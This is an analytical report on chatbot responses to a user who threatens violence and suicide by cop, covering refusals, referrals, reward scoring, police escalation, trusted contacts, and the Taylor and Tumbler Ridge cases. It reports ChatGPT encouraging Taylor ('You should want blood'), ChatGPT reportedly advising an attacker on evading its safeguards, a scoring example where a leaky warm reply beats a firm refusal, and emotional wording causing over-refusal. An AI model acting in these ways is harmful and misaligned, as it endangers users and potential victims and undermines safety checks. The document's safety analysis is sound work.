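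*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) reports on people who used chatbots during a mental health crisis, 26% of whom didn't want to burden another person. One respondent turned to ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort." The worker's closest friends may also be former colleagues, some of whom could be on his list. An assistant that tells him to call a friend would be assuming he has one he can turn to, so it should first ask who he could talk to.

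A user in Tang's study avoided the 988 line because she feared a call could bring the police to her door. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines may indeed involve the police or trace a caller's location when they believe someone is in imminent danger. An assistant should therefore not promise the worker that a call will stay between him and the counselor. It can truthfully say that the service is confidential except in cases of immediate danger, and that he can text if he would rather not speak.

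Users also complained that referrals felt dismissive. One felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. A professional said that offering only a crisis number could make people feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them." But the professionals generally wanted chatbots to refer people, because they thought unpredictable advice from a machine was riskier. One user who had resented a referral later decided ChatGPT had been right, though he acknowledged he was lucky to live ten minutes from a crisis center.

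One of the professionals suggested asking the person which of two services they would be more likely to use. Making even a small choice reminds them that they can still decide things. The assistant could simply ask the worker, "Would you rather call or text?"

### Staying with him without becoming his only company

The chatbots that persisted least with referrals to outside help tended to present themselves as the user's support instead (the correlation across the 17 was −0.80). In one conversation, the simulated user said he would rather keep talking to the chatbot, and Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about his safety in the same reply but no longer mentioned anyone else he could turn to.

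That is kind, but it may be the wrong thing to tell a lonely man. Gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to help someone in a suicidal crisis, aims to connect the person with help, and a helper who becomes the person's main support has missed that aim. An assistant may also be unable to keep that promise, since a company can close the account of a user who threatens violence.

Still, some people have little human company for a chatbot to displace. A disabled woman in Tang's study said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't fill her social calendar and would only leave her "more alone and more sad". Dependence tends to build over weeks or months, and the worker has said he has only days. Keeping him talking tonight is worth some risk of dependence later, as long as the assistant keeps asking who else could be with him.

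It is unknown how often an assistant should return to the subject after a user declines. Nepal and colleagues think dropping it after the user declines once is hard to justify, but they found no chatbot that did all of what they looked for, which was to persist, ask about safety, admit its limits and explore the user's reluctance. The problem may be getting worse, since the newer version persisted less in all five cases where they could compare two versions of a chatbot. Their simulated user had no history, always declined in the same scripted words and never mentioned a weapon, so the results may not apply to a real user, let alone to the worker.

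Clinical trials of staying in touch through caring letters and text messages have had mixed results, but Miller's advice on follow-up is at least practical. He tells officers to keep any reasonable offer they made during the crisis, partly because they may meet the man again. If the assistant offered the worker help with a wage claim and he comes back the next morning, it should ask how the night went and then help him with the claim.

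### Holding the refusal when he asks again

A man who wants a weapon badly enough might pretend to be suicidal to get a more lenient answer. Police face a more dangerous version of this trick. Miller warns that some people take advantage when an officer relaxes, luring him closer and then attacking. He advises officers to keep talking but stay at a safe distance. Similarly, an assistant should discuss the despair for as long as the user likes, but never the weapon. If the refusal doesn't depend on how the user feels, pretending to be suicidal will get him only a kind reply and a phone number to call for help.

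Emotional wording can affect what models do, but not necessarily in the user's favor. *EmoRSS* (2026) tests 512 requests with and without emotional wording, and proposes a way to stop emotion from making models refuse too much. If emotion makes models refuse more, that is mildly reassuring about users who feign despair, but it also means that people in real distress may be refused something harmless.

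Warmth could also weaken a refusal through training. The reward for safe completion multiplies helpfulness by safety, *r* = *h* × *s*. Suppose that a firm reply to the worker scores *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1, while a warmer one that lets slip a useful detail scores *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.9. The firm reply earns 0.70 and the leaky one earns 0.81. With these helpfulness scores, the leaky reply wins whenever

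*s* > 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78.

These scores are invented, and a strict scoring model would give any leak a score close to zero. But the formula allows a developer's model to make up for being slightly less safe by being much kinder.

Banerjee and colleagues propose that the model first rule out every harmful reply, then choose among the rest for qualities such as empathy and truthfulness. This excludes the leaky reply, however warm it is. Their published method is less strict. It weakens the model's harmful tendencies by adjusting its internal parameters, then uses a second model to steer each word toward the desired qualities. That makes a harmful reply less likely, but not impossible.

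Alibaba's *Oyster-I* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that bare refusals are unsafe because users try again or move to a less restricted system. One of Tang's interviewees switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Alibaba's researchers treat the exchange as a game in which the model moves first and chooses its reply by predicting how the user will react. With the worker, it would estimate whether each possible reply makes him more likely to answer, rephrase his request or leave.

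They trained a model on this principle and tested it on scenarios that mimic users who are distressed or misinformed but mean no harm. It scored 0.5627 on a combined measure of safety, helpfulness and guidance, a little below GPT-5's 0.6075. But on high-risk questions, it was safe 93.94% of the time, compared with 79.00% for GPT-5. A combined score can therefore favor the less safe model, the same problem as with the product above.

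The Alibaba model also scored 92.54 on a test of attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, close to the 95.84 of OpenAI's o1. Developers can evidently train a model to be both supportive and hard to trick. These models are more than a year old, and the tests score only replies, not what real users would do next. But the results support the fourth premise's claim that sympathy need not weaken the refusal, at least for developers who measure safety separately. The claim that sympathy need not add harm is less secure, since nobody has tested whether it strengthens a grievance.

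Repeated refusals need different wording from the first. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated 18 answers from an AI system. When two of the answers were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. People who strongly dislike uncertainty also judged the refusing systems more harshly overall.

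The system in that experiment declined factual questions because it lacked good information, so people may react differently to a refusal on safety grounds. Still, a reason is probably worth giving once and not four times. If the worker has said that nobody can come over, and then asks about the weapon again, the assistant might write:

> I still won't help with the weapon. You said nobody can come over tonight. Who did you talk to the last time things were this bad?

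### If he feels watched

A refusal can make a user worry about who else will see what they wrote. One participant in Tang's study was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age when the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and worried about what would happen to his information. A professional said clients react similarly after she has to act on their suicidal plans, and some say they won't tell her anything again. She can hope to repair the relationship over time, but she doubted that an AI could.

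If the worker stops confiding in the assistant, it loses its best evidence about him. He has reason to be wary, because OpenAI keeps safety summaries that can affect replies in later conversations. But concealing the summaries would be worse, since he would feel deceived if he found out.

Therapists deal with the problem by telling patients at the start when they would have to break confidentiality. Users and professionals in Tang's study also wanted chatbots to explain their limits early. A company could tell all its users in general terms that staff may read conversations about violence. It shouldn't publish the exact triggers, because an attacker could then avoid mentioning them. Some people will disclose less after reading such a notice, and no one knows how many.

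The sample reply doesn't mention monitoring, because raising it unprompted could sound like a threat. A reasonable developer might decide otherwise. But if the worker asks whether anyone else will see what he wrote, the assistant should tell him what it knows, even if he then ends the conversation.

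## When to bring in police, crisis services or someone the user trusts

If a company reports the dismissed worker to the police, officers may go to his home, which gives a man who wants police to kill him the confrontation he needs. If the company tells nobody and he attacks his old workplace, it will have known about his plan. The fourth design, a supportive refusal plus escalation, has to deal with both dangers, and both have already happened in some form.

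### Alex Taylor's last message

Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, was using chatbots to write a novel in early 2025 when he fell in love with "Juliet", a ChatGPT persona. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. Al-Sibai reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* that Taylor threatened OpenAI's chief executive in his chats, and that ChatGPT told him, "You should want blood." Taylor had stopped taking his medication without his father's knowledge.

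On April 25, Taylor and his father argued about the chatbot. Taylor punched his father, who called 911. Kashmir Hill, who first reported the case in The New York Times, writes that Taylor then picked up a knife and said he would commit suicide by cop. His father called again to warn police that his son was mentally ill and ask them to use nonlethal weapons. While waiting outside, Taylor told ChatGPT that he was dying that day and would make the police shoot him. ChatGPT replied with crisis resources. When officers arrived, Taylor charged at them and they shot and killed him.

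His father says that no crisis team came and nobody tried to de-escalate, according to WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*. The police chief says the shooting was justified and that his officers "didn't have time to plan anything less than lethal whatsoever." Police had not released the 911 calls when WPTV reported this, so outsiders couldn't check what the officers knew.

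Taylor put his intent in writing just before he died, and few cases in the research have such clear evidence of it. By then a helpline number was of little use, because only the people at the scene could still have changed the outcome.

His death is a warning about escalation because the police had about as good a report as they could hope for, from a father who knew the diagnoses and could see what was happening. A company would know less, and its report would pass through more people before it reached an officer.

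We can't tell from one death how often such warnings fail. Only about 1% of the people in the Los Angeles mental health unit's records died. The father may still have been right to call, since his son had just hit him and was armed.

It is also unclear what an earlier report would have done. Taylor had been threatening a named man for days. A visitor then might have found out about the medication or strengthened his belief that OpenAI was persecuting him. The best time to involve someone else was probably before he picked up the knife, but that was also when the danger was hardest to judge.

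### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. Some employees urged the company to tell Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI's leaders decided that the messages did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent planning". They closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

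The user kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed two relatives at home and then five children and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She died by suicide. Police did not shoot her, and nothing in the public record suggests she wanted them to, so this was not a suicide by cop.

OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that under its newer rules the company would report the first account if discovered today.

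Mother Jones points out that it is hard to know whether a report from OpenAI in June would have prevented the attack. Police already knew about the attacker. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. She also had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization. A report might have led someone to connect these facts, or it might have been filed without further action.

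The attack came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI's leaders may have been right that it wasn't imminent. That is a problem with the threshold, because pseudocommandos plan for weeks or months. A company that waits for signs of an imminent attack will miss many of them while there is still time to respond without armed officers.

The ban is harder to defend. OpenAI's staff were worried enough about this user to debate calling the police, yet she carried on after the ban without their noticing. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often work around a ban and keep refining their ideas. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI was trying to limit its own risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." An assistant can refuse every violent request while the account stays open, which answers the objection OpenAI could raise that it can't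 knowingly keep serving someone who fantasizes about shootings. A ban protects other people very little unless someone outside the company also hears about the danger.

By September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). Survivors allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning it and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass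 shooting lawsuits*).

The courts may have to decide how much the messages revealed, and few people have seen them. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In September Mother Jones published what it described as their contents, and reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT was failing to refuse, which is the first step in all four designs, and escalation would have been a backup for that failure.

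### Which rule applies to someone who presents both risks

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) set out the company's rules on referrals to police, two months after OpenAI closed the first Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI revised the rules before the February letter and described them again in its April 2026 statement on community safety.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
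| Threat to others | May tell police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm | Tells police if the risk is imminent and credible, even if the user hasn't given a target, means and timing |
| Self-harm | Does not tell police | Crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help; no mention of telling police |
| Both together | Not addressed | Not addressed |

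In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Research on suicide by cop gives another good reason not to: when a man threatens only himself, sending an armed officer, unlike sending most other people, could make his death more likely.

Read literally, both versions make the threat to others decisive, because a user who fits the first row of the table still fits it if he also fits the second. OpenAI seems to have followed that reading in 2026, when it reported a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself.

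The case went about as well as a referral can. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and officers first went to check that the woman was safe, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. She had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) puts the arrest about six days after the sheriff's office received the file. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) also reports that he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and that the judge gave him eight years' probation. He must wear an ankle monitor for two years, stay away from the woman and from guns, and complete a psychological program.

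Nobody can say whether the man arrested after OpenAI reported him would have killed the woman he threatened. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). The article also dates his threats to March, but the sheriff's office didn't get the messages until May. He had written that he would kill her by the end of the month. If he wrote that in March, his deadline had passed before local police knew about the threat.

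A user who says only that he will make the police shoot him is harder to classify. He wants to harm himself, but he has to threaten officers to do it, and other people often get hurt. He endangers officers only if they come, so a company should treat him as a suicide risk and not contact the police unless he is threatening someone else or, like Taylor, already has officers on the way. Taylor's messages to ChatGPT would have been worth passing on immediately if anyone at OpenAI could have read them in time.

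The worker has named other people, so whether to report him should depend on the threat, but the report should also describe his despair. Officers who know that he may want them to shoot can keep their distance and bring a clinician, in line with the police protocol for these calls. OpenAI doesn't say whether it passes such information on. In the Florida case, an officer said the file contained only the user's messages, so police couldn't see what ChatGPT had said to him.

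### Who reads the flagged conversations

Bringing in police, crisis services or someone the user trusts depends on a person reading the conversation first. In 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

A large company could pay people to read every plausible threat of attack, but probably not a conversation from every suicidal user. As a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each conversation. In the worked example on detection, a million aggrieved users who ask about weapons produce about 10,000 attack flags, which would take about 1,700 hours to read, or a week's work for about 42 people. But if 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning every week, reading one conversation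 from each would take 200,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 5,000 people. For most suicidal users, the assistant's reply is therefore likely to be the only response they get.

Some conversations never reach the reviewers. Businesses that buy ChatGPT for their staff get contracts that largely keep OpenAI from seeing their chats, and Mother Jones reports that more than nine million people use such accounts. One industry source called this "a total blind spot". An employee who plans to attack his workplace may well be using one of these accounts.

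OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. The small number for such a large service suggests that reviewers are selective, but it doesn't show whether they refer the right people.

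The outcomes matter most for users who were also suicidal. If all 200 had resembled the people in the Los Angeles records, and officers had handled them equally well, about two would have died. The real number may well be zero, because most of the 200 probably didn't want police to shoot them. But ordinary patrol officers might do worse than a specialist unit. OpenAI could settle this in its first safety report, which will cover the second half of 2026, by stating how many referred users had talked about suicide and whether police injured any of them.

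Other companies have published less. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. In one, the user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Such a threat is as real as any other, but a company is a poor judge of how seriously to take threats against its own boss. A published threshold would help outsiders check its decisions.

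### Telling someone he trusts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a gentler kind of escalation, introduced in May of that year. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start the conversation with them directly. OpenAI aims to have reviewers look at the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. OpenAI doesn't send them any of the chat.

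Alerting someone a suicidal user trusts avoids most of the problems with calling the police. The user agreed to it in advance and is told before it happens, and the person who turns up is unarmed and knows him. Trained crisis-line counselors also ask about friends and relatives who could help. However, OpenAI has not published results for its trusted-contact feature.

But the user has to set it up beforehand, and he needs someone to nominate. The Port Arthur gunman had no friends, so he could not have used it.

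More seriously, OpenAI designed the alert for self-harm alone. In most homicide-suicides the victim is a spouse or partner, and many people would choose theirs as the trusted contact. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is going to kill his wife and himself, and she is his trusted contact. The alert would encourage her to check on him without mentioning that he had threatened her. Before sending any alert, reviewers should check whether the user has threatened anyone who could be the contact. The same check would apply to the worker, whose contact might be a former colleague. OpenAI hasn't said whether its reviewers do this.

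OpenAI may notify parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Constantin reports that since July 2026 it has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It does not tell an adult user's friends or relatives about such a deactivation. An adult would have little reason to sign up for these notices, although a man afraid of what he might do could welcome the option.

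### What the law asks of therapists and chatbots

American therapists have had a duty to protect other people for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked campus police to detain him. They talked to him, thought he was rational and let him go. He never went back to therapy. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Most states now have some version of this rule, though some only permit a warning.

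The psychologist had told the police, but it didn't help. The patient lost contact with his therapist, and no one warned Tarasoff. A company risks a similar outcome when it reports a user and closes his account on the same day.

Under *Tarasoff*, a therapist can protect the intended victim by warning her, but OpenAI's published rules mention only law enforcement. A warning to the worker's former employer could protect his colleagues without sending anyone to his home. The police would probably have to deliver it, since an AI company can't easily verify the identities of the people he named. If he never meant to hurt anyone, the warning would damage his reputation and give him a new grievance, so it needs nearly as much evidence as a report to the police.

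In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeals court also treated suicide differently from threats to others, declining to extend the duty to warn to a patient who was a danger only to herself. OpenAI's separate rules for threats and self-harm therefore have a precedent, but a therapist, unlike a chatbot company, can arrange for a suicidal patient to go to a hospital.

No equivalent duty clearly applies to AI companies, and OpenAI denies having one in the Florida State University case. Huxiu notes that federal law lets a company disclose a user's messages in an emergency. This exception covers danger to "any person", so a company may also report self-harm, but OpenAI has chosen not to.

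Giansante, writing about Canada, thinks companies shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting users, and compares them with health professionals and with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering. Her complaint is fair because OpenAI faced no automatic penalty for getting Tumbler Ridge wrong. But banks are a risky model. When a bank reports an innocent customer, an analyst usually reads a file, but an AI company's report may send an officer to the door of someone who is innocent and suicidal. A company that fears penalties for not reporting will also report far too many people. A duty of reasonable care, which a company could meet in several ways, would suit these cases better.

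The first state laws on chatbots and crises include one that California passed in 2025, as ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* notes, and another from New York. Both require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Neither requires a protocol for threats to other people, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT may not count as a companion chatbot.

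If these laws apply to the worker's conversation, only his remark about next week, not his list of names, triggers a legal requirement. A company could meet the minimum with a helpline number, which is the second of the four designs. Even that is hard to do reliably. In October 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT failed to direct people to such resources 9% of the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If that rate held for the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning, the failures would affect about 100,000 people a week.

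### Sending someone other than the police

Crisis lines' policy is to call for an emergency response only when nothing less will keep someone alive. A counselor on the 988 line first tries to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe, such as having a friend come over or putting a weapon out of reach. If the caller is in immediate danger and won't agree to any such step, the counselor can send emergency services without the caller's consent. The federal agency that oversees 988 has said fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services.

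AI companies could copy the order of these steps. A supportive refusal already includes the first step, asking the worker who could be with him tonight. The next could be a live counselor inside the chat, who is better qualified than a company reviewer to judge whether he needs a visit. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT. That would probably help the worker more than a phone number, since he wouldn't have to repeat his story to a stranger on another service.

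A mobile crisis team is usually two people with mental health training who go to someone in crisis. They are a much better choice than the police for a person who threatens only himself and has no weapon. But many teams won't go without police to someone who is armed or threatening others, so they might not go to the worker. The Los Angeles unit, which pairs officers with clinicians, suits him better because it brings some protection as well as someone whose job is to talk. Many places have no such unit, and a company across the country may not know which ones do. O'Leary promised Canadian officials direct contacts with their police, and contacts with local crisis services would be just as useful.

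### False alarms, silence and privacy

Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports they received. The base rates support his point about false alarms, since nearly all of the attack flags in the worked example were wrong. OpenAI has also cited the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes users and their families.

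A company should require much more than a flag before reporting a user. The worker has given names and a date, which made a report reasonable even on cautious assumptions, and the assistant can learn more by asking whether he means to do it and whether he has a weapon. The company could still be wrong about him, but if he is suicidal and no danger to others, he still needs someone to visit him, and the harm would come mainly from sending the wrong person.

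His answers to those questions could end up in a police file, even though he gave them to someone who seemed to care. This is another reason to tell users in advance that staff may read their chats.

Huxiu raises a related worry, that people who fear a report will censor themselves and so hide the danger. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would do the same, and there is some evidence that he was right. Griffin Edwards, an economist, compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. That estimate seems too large, since people in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, and other differences between the states may explain part of it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always means fewer deaths. An AI user who feels watched can also easily download a model and run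 it on his own computer, where no reviewer will see what he writes.

A narrow, clearly stated rule would let most suicidal users speak freely, because they would know that talking about their own suicide would never by itself bring the police. OpenAI came close to saying this in August 2025, when it wrote that it was "currently" not referring such cases to the police. It did not repeat the promise in its April 2026 statement and should do so now.

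The privacy objection is partly about how much a company hands over. Trusted contacts receive none of the chat, while the Florida sheriff's office received two months of it. Police who need to find the worker tonight need only his name, the threat, the date and a warning that he may want to die. If they want the rest of the chat, including what he said about his marriage, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

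Some threat assessors would take the decision away from the company. Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. More people would then read private messages, and the review might be too slow when someone threatens to act within hours. But the worker has given himself until next week. In a day or two, a threat assessment team could find out whether he owns a gun and who is still close to him, and then decide whether to send an officer, a clinician or his brother.
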